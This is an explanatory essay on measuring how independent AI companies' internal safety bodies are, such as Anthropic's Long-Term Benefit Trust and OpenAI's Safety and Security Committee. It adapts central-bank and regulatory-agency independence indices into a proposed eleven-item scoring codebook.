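# Measuring the legal and actual independence of AI developers' safety bodies

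## What independence means for a company's own safety body

Some companies that develop advanced AI have set up a safety body, which is a trust, board or committee meant to put safety or the public interest ahead of the company's commercial interest. The best-known examples are the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A safety body is of little use unless it can resist the people who run and finance the company. Those people usually helped to design it and choose its first members, so outsiders have reason to check its independence before relying on it. Economists faced a similar problem with central banks, and they responded by scoring the laws that govern each bank and counting observable events, such as how often a government replaces the bank's governor. Both methods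 can be adapted to AI developers.

### A relation with three parts

"Independent" is too vague a term to measure. A usable statement of independence specifies whom the safety body is independent from, which decisions its independence covers, and what protects that independence.

The overseen party consists of the company's executives, founders and investors. Their interests differ, so protecting a safety body from one group may not protect it from another. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the LTBT's members hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits, which removes one obvious reason to side with investors. According to the same announcement, however, existing members select new ones "in consultation with the company", so executives keep a voice in who joins.

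The decisions at stake include choosing the company's directors, approving the release of a model, and halting a training run (the long computation that produces a model). A safety body may have authority over one of these decisions but not the others. For example, a committee with the final say on releases may have no authority over training. By the time it reviews a release, the company has already built the model and may be using it internally.

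Protection means whatever stops the overseen party from getting its way despite the body's decisions. It includes fixed terms of office, limits on dismissal, a right to see internal information and the absence of an override route. An override route is a lawful way to cancel the body's decision, change its powers or abolish it without its consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has one by design. A large enough majority of stockholders can amend the Trust over its members' objections, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel.

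The claim that "the LTBT is independent" can be checked once it states whom its members are independent of, in which decisions, and why. The full claim would be that its members are independent of investors in choosing certain directors, because they have no financial stake and select their own successors. Any part of this claim could be false even if the others are true.

### The two bodies and the company law behind them

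Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state, in both these cases Delaware. The certificate sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and each class's voting rights. Stockholders ordinarily elect a board of directors, which selects and oversees the chief executive. As Anthropic explained when it introduced the Trust in 2023, only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, so directors are usually under pressure to serve stockholders' financial interests.

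The directors of a public benefit corporation balance stockholders' returns against a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The directors largely decide how much weight each interest gets, so a company that wants to bind itself more tightly has to add other constraints. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce the public purpose.

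Anthropic added a trust. A trustee holds property and must use it as the terms of the trust direct. Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, and must use them to serve the company's purpose rather than a set of beneficiaries. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Class T shares carry the right to elect and remove directors who, under the plans in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, make up a majority of the board.

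OpenAI's safety body, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is a board committee, a small group of directors who handle part of the full board's work. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation says the SSC governs safety and security practices across the whole enterprise. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to halt releases it finds unsafe.

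The LTBT chooses directors, while the SSC reviews decisions. A trustee who thinks a model is dangerous can advise the board and join the other trustees in replacing directors, but the new directors would still have to act. In Anthropic's 2023 description, the board, not the Trust, makes "the decisions of consequence", and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power in the prospectus for the trustees to dismiss the chief executive. The SSC can order a halt itself. But a committee normally gets its members and remit from a parent board, whereas the trustees fill their own vacancies. Neither design is plainly more independent, and a fair comparison has to score both on the same items while recognizing that they do different jobs.

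Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee resembles the SSC in form more than the LTBT does, but it is separate from the LTBT, so its powers should not count towards the LTBT's score.

### Legal and actual independence

Legal (de jure) independence is the independence that governing documents grant a safety body, which can differ greatly from the actual (de facto) independence it has in practice.

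A safety committee can lose its power to constrain a company without any change to its charter. Suppose a developer creates a five-member committee whose members serve six-year terms and can be removed only for proven misconduct. The committee fills its own vacancies, and no model can be released without a majority vote. This charter would score near the top of a scale of legal independence. Suppose also that the company sends the committee its test results the evening before each vote. Two members keep asking for more time, so the chief executive stops inviting them to briefings, and both resign within a year. The chief executive's office suggests one candidate for each vacancy, and the remaining members accept. The company then offers its next model to ten million users as a "research preview" without a vote, because the charter requires one only for a "release".

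The economists Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, object to relying on the law alone because laws are incomplete and because practice can depart even from a clear text. They write that gaps in the law fill up with "tradition at best" and "power politics at worst". The "research preview" is a case of incompleteness, and the single name for each vacancy is a departure from an explicit rule.

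A safety body can also be more independent in practice than it is legally. A purely advisory committee may in fact decide every release if its chair has enough standing that the company could not risk a public resignation.

A body can hold a power, use it lawfully and still fail to make its decision last, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later after what TIME calls a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned. This single episode involved the full board, not the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so it is weak evidence about how the SSC would fare today.

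### Why central banks are the model, and where the comparison is weak

A central bank manages a country's currency and influences interest rates. A government that promises low inflation will sometimes be tempted to break its promise, for example to cover a deficit with newly created money or to have the bank rescue an insolvent state enterprise. Cukierman and colleagues observe that most governments recognise the long-run benefit of stable prices, but that other goals "often loom larger in the short run". Their paper opens with a children's story in which Frog, trying not to eat any more cookies, puts them in a box, ties it with string and sets it on a high shelf, while Toad points out at every step that they can still get at the cookies. A government can restrain itself more effectively than Frog by handing the decision to someone it cannot easily command. The promise then depends less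 on the government's willpower, and people have more reason to believe it.

An AI developer is in a comparable position. It may sincerely promise to hold back a model until it has good evidence that the model is safe, and then find that a competitor is about to launch. Israel described a similar conflict to TIME, saying that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. A safety body takes part of the launch decision away from the people under the most direct commercial pressure.

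The comparison is weakest on who writes the rules. A central bank's rules come from a statute that also binds the government, and changing it normally takes an open vote in a legislature. A company writes its own charter, and its directors and stockholders can usually amend it. The difference is large, but it is one of degree, since Cukierman and colleagues concede that a central bank's authority ultimately depends on the government too. The difference also extends to enforcement. Morley and colleagues explain that the parties who may enforce the LTBT's trust agreement include the company and groups of long-standing stockholders, and these are largely the people the Trust exists to check.

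OpenAI is a partial exception, because outside authorities helped set the SSC's terms, though not by statute. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained undertakings from it. California's are in a signed agreement with the state, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's terms, summarised by Delaware News (2025), keep the SSC within the nonprofit and let it halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. They also require the operating company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This gives directors much less flexibility than Israel described. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and regards the mission-only duty as the most important.

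There is also much less data on AI safety bodies than on central banks. Cukierman and colleagues had up to 72 countries, data going back to the 1950s, and an outcome, inflation, to test their scores against. They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors tracked inflation more closely. This finding is the main reason to look beyond the documents. With two AI safety bodies, a few years of history and no agreed measure of how safe a developer's conduct has been, nobody can yet run the equivalent test. A score for the LTBT or the SSC therefore describes the body's position relative to the party it oversees and does not predict how safe the company's models will be.

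### Independence is not quality

A body can be fully independent and still do its job badly. Its members may lack the expertise to read a safety evaluation, spend too little time on the work, or understand everything and still make the wrong decision. None of this lowers an independence score, and an excellent committee should still score low if the chief executive can dissolve it at will. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the LTBT in July 2026, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, drew the same distinction by praising his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment". Each of these qualities needs its own evidence.

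In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his October 2026 reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) concludes that the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's summary of the trustees' experience gives him some support, since it lists global health, national security, law, policy and economics but no technical work on AI. That may be a serious shortcoming in the Trust's quality, but it does not make the trustees any less independent. Mowshowitz also claims that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the Trust. This claim does bear on independence and needs checking against the documents.

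Independence and competence overlap somewhat in practice. Cukierman and colleagues say that a central bank's actual independence depends partly on the quality of its research department and the personalities of key individuals. The same is probably true of a company's safety body, since a committee that cannot analyse test results for itself has to accept the company's reading of them, whatever its charter provides. Competence therefore matters to the measurement only where it changes who really decides.

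Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first LTBT trustees and joined the SSC in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a broader standard than independence. Results are a separate matter, but measures of independence can use the behaviour that concerns the safety body: who leaves it, who replaces them, and what happens when it disagrees with the company.

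The researcher first collects the governing documents, including certificates of incorporation, trust agreements, committee charters and undertakings to public authorities. They then score the documents from the text alone, so that knowledge of a later dispute does not affect how a clause is read. After scoring, the researcher compiles the record of appointments, departures and conflicts and compares it with the scores to see where practice has followed the documents.

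## How central banks' legal independence is scored

Cukierman and colleagues based their legal index only on the written text of each central bank's law, and coded only a few narrow and fairly precise features of it. They measured practice separately, by counting how often governors changed and by giving specialists a questionnaire.

### Sixteen items in four groups

Four of the index's 16 items concern the bank's chief executive (usually called the governor). Three concern policy formulation: who sets monetary policy, who has the final word when the bank and the government disagree, and whether the bank has an active role in drawing up the government's budget. One concerns the bank's stated objectives, and the other eight concern limits on its lending to the government. Each item gets a code from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). The codes for four of the items most relevant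 to a company's safety body are listed below.

| Item | Provision in the law and its code |
|---|---|
| Chief executive's term | More than 8 years 1.00; between 6 and 8 years 0.75; 5 years 0.50; 4 years 0.25; anything shorter, or a term left to the appointer's discretion, 0.00 |
| Who appoints the chief executive | The bank's board 1.00; a council of the board, executive and legislature 0.75; the legislature 0.50; the executive collectively, such as a cabinet, 0.25; one or two members of the executive 0.00 |
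| Dismissal | No provision for it 1.00; only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.83; at the discretion of the bank's board 0.67; at the legislature's discretion 0.50; unconditionally by the legislature 0.33; at the executive's discretion 0.17; unconditionally by the executive 0.00 |
| Final word in a conflict | The bank, on its legally defined objectives, 1.00; the government, but only on issues outside the bank's defined goals or when the bank is divided, 0.80; a council of the bank, executive and legislature 0.60; the legislature 0.40; the executive, subject to due process and possible protest by the bank, 0.20; the executive unconditionally 0.00 |

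These codes are based on the view that the main threat to a central bank comes from ministers, who have the strongest short-term reasons to want low interest rates. A governor appointed by one minister therefore scores 0, while one appointed by the legislature scores 0.50. Anyone who uses the scale for another kind of institution has to reconsider who threatens its independence.

Laws that omit a provision are hard to score. A law with no provision for dismissal gets 1.00, more than a law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy. This may be defensible for a public office created by statute, but it would be a poor rule for a company committee. If a charter doesn't cover dismissal, ordinary company law applies, and it usually lets the parent board change a committee's membership. Many central bank laws also have no separate provision on who has the final word in a conflict.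 In those cases, Cukierman and colleagues relied on their impression of the whole law, which is a looser procedure than their two rules suggest.

The objectives item measures how far a bank's legal mandate puts price stability ahead of other goals, which its designers acknowledge is not independence in the ordinary sense. A bank gets 1.00 if price stability is its major or only objective and it has the final word in conflicts with other government goals. It gets 0.60 if its other objectives are compatible with price stability, and 0.40 if they could conflict with it, as full employment could. A law that states no objectives gets 0.20, and one whose stated objectives leave out price stability gets 0. Cukierman and colleagues regarded only the West German and Philippine mandates as unequivocal.

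The index scores lending rules because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can make it create money, however secure the governor's job is. For ordinary loans, which the index calls advances, a ban gets 1.00, a strict limit (such as 15 percent of government revenue) 0.67, a loose limit 0.33 and no limit 0. The other lending items include who sets the terms, who may borrow, how soon the borrower must repay and at what interest rate.

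### From codes to a score

Under Zambia's law in the 1960s and 1970s, the governor had a five-year term (0.50), the cabinet made the appointment (0.25), dismissal was possible only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), and the governor could hold no other government office (1.00). The average of the four codes is 2.58 / 4 = 0.645. The chief executive group has a weight of 0.20 in the index, so these provisions add 0.645 × 0.20 = 0.129 to the bank's total.

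In the policy formulation group, the item on who has the final word counts for half and the other two items for a quarter each. The objectives item and the first four lending items are each a separate component, and the last four lending items are combined into one by a simple average. This reduces the 16 items to eight components, and the index is their weighted sum. The table shows this procedure applied to the published codes of three countries for the 1980s.

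| Component | Weight | West Germany | United States | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Policy formulation | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Limits on advances | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Limits on lending through securities | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Who sets the terms of lending | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
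| Who may borrow | 0.05 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Four smaller lending limits | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| **Legal index** | **1.00** | **0.69** | **0.48** | **0.10** |

West Germany had the highest score of the decade, 0.69 out of a possible 1, and Poland had the lowest, 0.10. The median was about a third, and the United States ranked seventh with only 0.48. A score on this index is therefore easier to interpret as a position among other banks than as a percentage of some ideal, which makes it harder to interpret when only two institutions are scored.

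Cukierman and colleagues assigned the United States no code for who formulates monetary policy or for how its law defines lending limits. When a code is missing, they drop the item and spread its weight proportionally over the rest of its group. In the American score for policy formulation, the final word (0.20) therefore counts for two thirds and the budget role (0.00) for one third, which gives 0.13. If a whole component is missing, the remaining components share its weight. In every case they published, the components present carried at least 0.7 of the total weight.

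The rule in effect gives a missing item about the same score as its neighbours. This hardly matters for the United States, where counting both missing items as zero would lower the total only from 0.48 to 0.46. It matters much more for China, whose row has no code for who appoints the governor, for dismissal, for who formulates policy or for three of the lending items. China's published score is 0.29, but it would be 0.18 with zeros in all the gaps and 0.54 with ones. Where documents are unpublished or incomplete, that range is more informative than the single figure.

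The index also treats time coarsely. Each country gets one code per item for each of four periods, each roughly a decade long. If a law changed during a period, the code reflects the version in force for at least half of that period. This was tolerable because central bank laws changed slowly at the time.

### What other indices changed

A year earlier, the economists Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini (1991) published a simpler index for 18 advanced economies. It asks 15 questions, nearly all with a yes-or-no answer, and adds up the points. Eight questions concern political independence, such as whether the governor's term exceeds five years and whether the bank can set policy without government approval. Seven concern economic independence, such as whether the government can obtain credit automatically. One question gives two points if the central bank has no responsibility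 for supervising other banks, so the maximum score is 16. The three economists called any method of combining the items "unavoidably arbitrary" and chose addition because it was the simplest.

Their index also covers the rest of the board, whereas Cukierman and colleagues' 1992 index coded only the chief executive's position. A government that has no power over the governor may still be able to fill the other seats with its own people or place an official on the board. The omission would be serious for a trust or a committee, where the members decide together.

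*Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) merges the two older indices and extends them to 42 criteria in six dimensions: the governor and board, monetary policy and conflict resolution, objectives, lending to the government, financial independence, and reporting and disclosure. The additions include whether board members' terms are staggered, whether the governor can be reappointed, and who approves the bank's budget. The financial items are needed because a government can put pressure on a governor who is hard to remove by restricting the bank's funding. Each dimension's score is the unweighted average of its items, and the index is the unweighted average of the six dimension scores.

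Romelli also dates the scores, recalculating a bank's score for each year in which its charter changed and counting a reform only when the score moves. In 155 countries between 1923 and 2023, he finds more than 2,000 changes to central bank legislation but only 370 reforms, of which 279 raised independence and 91 lowered it. A single reform can move the score a long way, as in 2010, when the Central Bank of West African States went from 0.36 to 0.81. Dated scores suit company charters well, because charters are easy to amend and an undated score may describe one that is no longer in force.

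Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024) make the most thorough criticism of this family of indices in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They object first to partial credit. Suppose a bank's own board appoints its governor for ten years and the governor may hold no other office, but the government can dismiss the governor at any time for no reason. Under the 1992 codes, this governor's position still earns 0.15 of the available 0.20, even though a ten-year term means little when the government can end it at will.

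Adrian and colleagues therefore built their own index from ten all-or-nothing metrics. A chief executive counts as independent only if the term is longer than the electoral cycle, someone outside the executive branch takes part in the appointment, dismissal requires a cause unrelated to policy, the post is paid, and the holder has no other senior executive position. A law that fails any of these conditions scores 0. The Zambian provisions described above, which scored 0.645 in 1992, would score 0 on this metric because the cabinet alone made the appointment. Of the 151 monetary authorities they scored, only 25 percent passed on the chief executive and 17 percent on the governing body.

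The stricter rule closes the loophole but loses information. A law that meets four of the five conditions scores the same as one that meets none, and a reform that fixes one of several defects may not change the score. Averaging is fairer when each clause gives some protection by itself, but it is misleading when one clause can cancel the rest, as dismissal at will cancels a long term. An override route also looks like a clause that can cancel the rest.

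### Who chooses the weights

The second objection is to the weights in the 1992 index, which Cukierman and colleagues set by their own judgment of what was most plausible. The eight lending items carry half of the total weight. The item on who formulates monetary policy carries only 5 percent according to Adrian and colleagues, or 3.75 percent under the original paper's averaging rule. A bank that has no say over monetary policy but is barred from all lending to the government can therefore outscore, on these items, a bank that controls policy fully and may lend within strict limits.

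Giving dimensions equal weights can still give their items unequal weights. Romelli gives each of his six dimensions a sixth of the total, but financial independence contains 12 items and objectives only one. Adrian and colleagues calculate that the bank's right to approve its own budget therefore counts for 1.4 percent of the index, and its statutory objective for 16.67 percent. Splitting one dimension into two would raise the combined share of its items from a sixth of the total to two sevenths. The way items are grouped therefore affects their weights, even if nobody intends it to.

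Adrian and colleagues surveyed 193 monetary authorities, asking senior officials to rate the importance of each metric for central banks in general, from 0 ("should not be considered") to 5 ("critical"). Four randomly chosen groups saw the metrics in different orders, so that an item's position in the list would not affect its average rating. Eighty-seven authorities replied, mostly through their governors or heads of legal departments. Financial independence, which the 1992 index does not cover, received the most "critical" ratings, 64 out of 87.

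The survey is better evidence than one author's judgment, but it relied on central bankers to judge which protections central bankers need. It also drew replies from 86 percent of advanced economies but only 32 percent of low-income developing countries. The respondents rated nearly every metric highly, so weights proportional to the average ratings would be close to the 10 percent that each of the ten metrics gets under equal weighting. They would run from about 9.5 percent for the ban on short-term lending to about 10.8 percent for financial independence. Adrian and colleagues leave for later work whether the two weightings produce significantly different scores, but a large difference would be surprising given these figures.

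In 2002, Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the central bank method to regulatory agencies, the bodies that oversee markets such as energy and telecommunications. His index gives equal weight to five groups of items: the status of the agency's head, the status of its management board, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. The index leaves out price stability and lending to the government, which makes it a closer model for a safety body than the original.

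Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2012), in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, replaced the chosen weights with a statistical model. Models of this type come from educational testing, where an examiner wants to infer a pupil's ability, which nobody can observe directly, from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the unobserved quantity is the agency's formal independence, and the "answers" are the provisions in its statute. For a yes-or-no item, a common version of the model is

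P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agency's independence, b is the item's difficulty, meaning how independent an agency typically has to be before its statute contains the provision, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the provision separates more independent agencies from less independent ones. Suppose b is 0, and compare an agency at θ = 1 with one at θ = −1. If a is 2, the probabilities of having the provision are 0.88 and 0.12, so finding it in a statute is informative. If a is 0.2, they are 0.55 and 0.45, and finding it tells the researcher almost nothing. The computer estimates a and b for all items, and θ for all agencies, from the pattern of provisions across the whole sample. Items with high discrimination then count for more in the final scores. The model also yields a margin of error for each agency, which a hand-weighted sum does not.

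This approach estimates the weights from how provisions occur together, so it needs many agencies, and two safety bodies are far too few. Even with a large sample, the weights reflect which provisions tend to appear together in statutes, and these may not be the ones that protect an agency best. A clause that every agency has, or one that appears at random, will get little weight even if an agency's independence depends on it.

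Most evidence from central banks suggests that the choice of weights makes little difference. Cukierman and colleagues report that their weighted index correlates highly with an equally weighted one. Giving the eight components in the table above equal weight moves West Germany from 0.69 to 0.66 and the United States from 0.48 to 0.51, and leaves Poland at 0.10. But this stability depends on banks that score high on one component also tending to score high on the others. If one body scores 0.8 on appointments and 0.2 on decision-making power, and another scores the reverse, the weights alone determine which scores higher overall. The LTBT, which chooses directors, and the SSC, which can halt a release, may differ in this way.

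### When coders disagree

Two people can read the same law and assign different codes. The indices of 1991 and 1992 allow a partial check of how often this happens, because separate teams coded many of the same countries. Romelli, citing a 1998 paper by Gabriel Mangano, notes that the two indices share only nine features. Mangano compared the teams' readings of the law on these features and found that they often disagreed.

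Two studies coded the United States differently. Robin Bade and Michael Parkin, who classified 12 central banks in the 1980s, treated the Federal Reserve as the final authority on monetary policy, according to Adrian and colleagues. Cukierman and colleagues gave the United States 0.20 on who has the final word in a conflict, the code for a law under which the executive prevails, subject to due process and possible protest by the bank. The two questions differ slightly in wording, so the difference need not reflect carelessness. Cukierman and colleagues also often had to code this item from a general impression of the law, so one would expect readers to disagree on it.

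Replacing the disputed 0.20 with 1.00 would raise the American total from 0.48 to about 0.56, roughly level with Greece in fourth place. That is more than twice the effect of switching to equal weights. A dispute over a standalone item could change the total even more, because objectives and advances each make up 0.15 of the index, while no single chief executive item normally makes up more than 0.05.

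An institution's description of itself can also differ from the law. In an IMF survey where central banks report on their own arrangements, Adrian and colleagues found that several banks named price stability as their primary objective, although the legal texts suggested otherwise. These banks may have been describing how they actually behave. But a coder who works only from the legal text must follow it rather than relying on a bank's account of the law or a company's web page about its trust or committee.

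Scoring laws always requires some judgement, but researchers can make that judgement visible. Adrian and colleagues had two research officers score the laws and check each other's work. The cases they flagged as ambiguous and a random sample were then reviewed. This process should catch many errors, but it doesn't show how often two readers would disagree without seeing each other's answers, and Adrian and colleagues don't publish that figure.

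When there are only a few safety bodies to score, a stricter procedure is practical. Two coders work separately from the same dated documents and quote the clause that supports each code. They compare results only when both have finished. They can then correct oversights, such as an amendment that one coder missed. Where they interpret a clause differently, they should publish both readings and the total that each produces, because an agreed compromise code would hide where the document is unclear. A reader with legal training can then check the disputed clause and decide which reading is right.

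## Turning the method into a codebook for AI safety bodies

Researchers cannot score a company's safety body with a codebook written for central banks, because some items would give misleading answers and others would not apply. The eleven-item codebook below is a new proposal. Its form comes from the central bank indices, and its content draws on work about AI ethics boards, proposals for internal audit at AI developers, and stock-exchange tests for independent directors. Nobody has tried it on a large sample, and the boundaries between its codes are judgement calls that other researchers may want to change.

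### What does not carry over

The 1992 scale gives 0 to a term shorter than four years. *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* (Romelli, 2024) adds an item that gives another 0 if the governor can be reappointed without limit, because a governor who hopes for a second term may favour the politicians who decide on it. Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, would score poorly on both items. But Morley and colleagues say the terms are short so that trustees regularly re-evaluate one another. The trustees fill their own seats after consulting the company, so a trustee who wants another year mainly has to satisfy the other trustees.

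A short term makes members dependent on the overseen party only if that party controls renewal. If the chief executive decided renewals, a one-year term would be a serious weakness, because members would have to stay in the chief executive's favor to keep their seats each year. If colleagues decide, a majority can quietly drop a dissenter, but that matters here mainly if the overseen party has influence over the majority.

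The four-year threshold also loses its meaning, since it reflects the length of an electoral cycle. The relevant events in AI development are much more frequent. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so even a one-year term covers about three releases.

Central bank codes also treat the legislature as a partly neutral third party. A company has no obvious counterpart to a legislature. Its stockholders' meeting resembles one, but investors belong to the party being overseen.

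Limits on lending have no counterpart either. The equivalent danger is that a company gets its way, even when the safety body's members are secure in their posts, by changing the body's powers, abolishing it or keeping decisions away from it. The codebook replaces the lending items with items on these three possibilities.

### The eleven items

Coders choose among only three codes. A finer scale would record more differences between documents but give coders more boundaries to disagree about.

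| Item | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The overseen party fills vacancies, can veto candidates or supplies the only candidates | The members or an outside authority fill vacancies, but must consult the overseen party | The overseen party has no formal role | Appointment clause of the trust agreement, charter or bylaws |
| Term and renewal | The overseen party decides on renewal, and terms are under three years or have no fixed length | The overseen party decides after at least three years, or others decide after consulting it | The overseen party has no say, or members serve one non-renewable term of at least three years | Term clause of the same documents |
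| Removal | The overseen party can remove members without cause | Others can remove them without cause, or the overseen party can do so only for a stated cause | Removal requires misconduct or incapacity, and the overseen party does not judge whether it has occurred | Removal clause, and company or trust law where the documents are silent |
| Financial and employment ties | No rule excludes the company's executives or employees | Rules exclude current employees but allow equity or substantial business dealings | Rules also exclude recent employees and equity, and limit payments and donations to members' other organisations | Charter and conflict-of-interest policy |
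| Decisions it can make alone | The body only advises | It settles part of the outcome, such as a minority of board seats, or only the cases that the company refers to it | It settles the outcome, and the company cannot keep a case away from it | Certificate of incorporation, charter and undertakings to public authorities |
| Final word | The overseen party can reverse a decision by its ordinary procedure | Reversal needs a special majority or an independent parent board | Only the body itself or a court can reverse a decision | Charter, bylaws and undertakings |
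| Mandate | No stated safety or public purpose | A safety or public purpose alongside commercial aims, with no order of priority | Safety or the public interest comes first in a conflict | Purpose clause |
| Access to information | The company chooses what to share | The body has a right to information, but the company judges the exceptions, or the right leaves out staff or technical evidence | The right covers documents, staff and technical evidence, and the company does not judge the exceptions alone | Information agreement or charter |
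| Budget, staff and lawyers | The company approves each expense, or the documents provide nothing | The body can hire its own advisers, but the company sets the budget | The body sets its budget or has funding secured for several years, and hires its own staff and lawyers | Funding agreement or charter |
| Override routes | The overseen party can change the body's powers or abolish it by its ordinary procedure | Such a change needs a special majority or an independent parent board | Such a change needs the consent of the body or a public authority | Amendment clauses of every governing document |
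| Enforcement | Nobody can sue to uphold the body's powers, or only the overseen party can | The body or an independent outsider can sue, but not both | Both can sue | Trust agreement, undertakings and state law |

A parent board may contain executives and investors as well as outsiders, so it needs a separate rule. Coders treat it as part of the overseen party if executives, founders and investors hold, or have the power to fill, a majority of its seats. Otherwise they treat it as independent, but an unrestricted power it holds scores 0.5 rather than 1, because even independent directors share responsibility for the company's business.

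The same test applies to appointments made through intermediaries, such as those to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that Meta appoints the trustees of a trust, who appoint the board's members. If Meta can still replace the trustees, coders should count Meta as the appointer.

### Choosing, keeping and removing members

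The company chooses the first members of almost any body it creates, so an appointment item that penalised this would give nearly every body the same score. The codebook therefore scores how the body fills later vacancies and leaves the first members to the record of conduct. The first choice still matters a great deal, and Schuett and colleagues think a separate formation committee will often be advisable. They also warn that if the company appoints later members too, it can influence the body's direction over time.

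They also propose a strict rule that removing a member should require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the body's code of conduct, and should never follow from a substantive decision. The codebook gives a score of 1 for somewhat weaker protection, which requires misconduct or incapacity and an independent judgement that it has occurred, but not a special majority. On a committee of four or five, requiring a special majority could let one or two friends block the removal of a member who really has misbehaved.

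Coders score the term clause and the removal clause separately because they protect against different kinds of pressure. A member who cannot be removed may still soften a judgement to win renewal, and a six-year term gives little security if the company can end it at any time.

### What stock-exchange tests leave out

The best-known tests of ties between a company and its overseers are those for directors of listed companies. The New York Stock Exchange requires most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Directors do not count as independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years, or if they received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve-month period in those years, excluding directors' fees and some deferred pay. They are also disqualified if they currently work for a firm whose dealings with the company in any of the last three fiscal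 years exceeded $1 million or 2 percent of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater. Similar rules cover close relatives. The board must also find that the director has no material relationship with the company.

The exchange's numerical tests are precise enough for two coders to apply in the same way, and the codebook borrows their three-year period for recent employment. But the exchange is concerned more narrowly with independence from management, and it does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar by itself. A venture capitalist with a large stake could therefore count as an independent director of an AI developer, although investors are part of the overseen party. A conflict rule that only copied the exchange's tests would get 0.5 for ties.

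The 2 percent threshold is also generous to people who work for large suppliers. If a supplier of computing power has revenue of $10 billion, its employee passes this test as long as the supplier does no more than $200 million of business with the developer in a year. The board could still find the relationship material, but it would be judging one of its own members.

Donations matter more for AI safety bodies than for most boards, because many people with the right expertise run or work for nonprofits. Under the exchange's rules, a director who is chief executive of a nonprofit does not automatically lose independent status if the company donates to it. The company only has to disclose donations above $1 million or 2 percent of the nonprofit's revenue. Someone whose organisation depends on the developer's money has a reason to avoid disputes with the developer, so a code of 1 requires a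 limit on donations as well as on payments.

The exchange also exempts a company from needing an independent board majority or independent committees for nominations and pay if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. These are the companies where outside directors have the least power to resist the controlling holder. Even if all the directors are independent, a researcher cannot infer from this whether they can stop a release, or whether stockholders will replace them if they try.

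Coders should score the rule on members' ties to the developer, not the ties members currently have. A committee whose members own no shares in the developer gets no credit if no rule prevents them from buying some. Members' actual holdings belong in the behavioural record.

### Decisions, the final word and the mandate

A safety body can have authority on paper over decisions that the company never brings to it. Axon, a maker of tasers and police technology, had an ethics board of eleven outside members. In 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues. A body scores at most 0.5 on the decisions item if the company controls which cases the body sees. It scores 1 only if the documents tie review to an observable event, such as access by anyone outside the company, so that the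 company cannot avoid review by calling a release a "research preview".

Procedural rules can have the same effect as a missing power. If the body can meet only when the company calls a meeting, it cannot respond to an emergency that the company would prefer to ignore. If the quorum, the number of members who must be present for a valid vote, is very high, a few absences can prevent any decision. Schuett and colleagues point out that such rules can bias a body towards inaction. Whether inaction protects the public depends on what happens when the body makes no decision. If the charter forbids release without the body's approval, the model stays unreleased, but if the company may release the model unless the body objects, the company benefits from the delay.

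Coders should note beside the code which decision the body can make. The power to choose directors and the power to halt a release can both be coded as 1, so the code alone does not show which power the body has.

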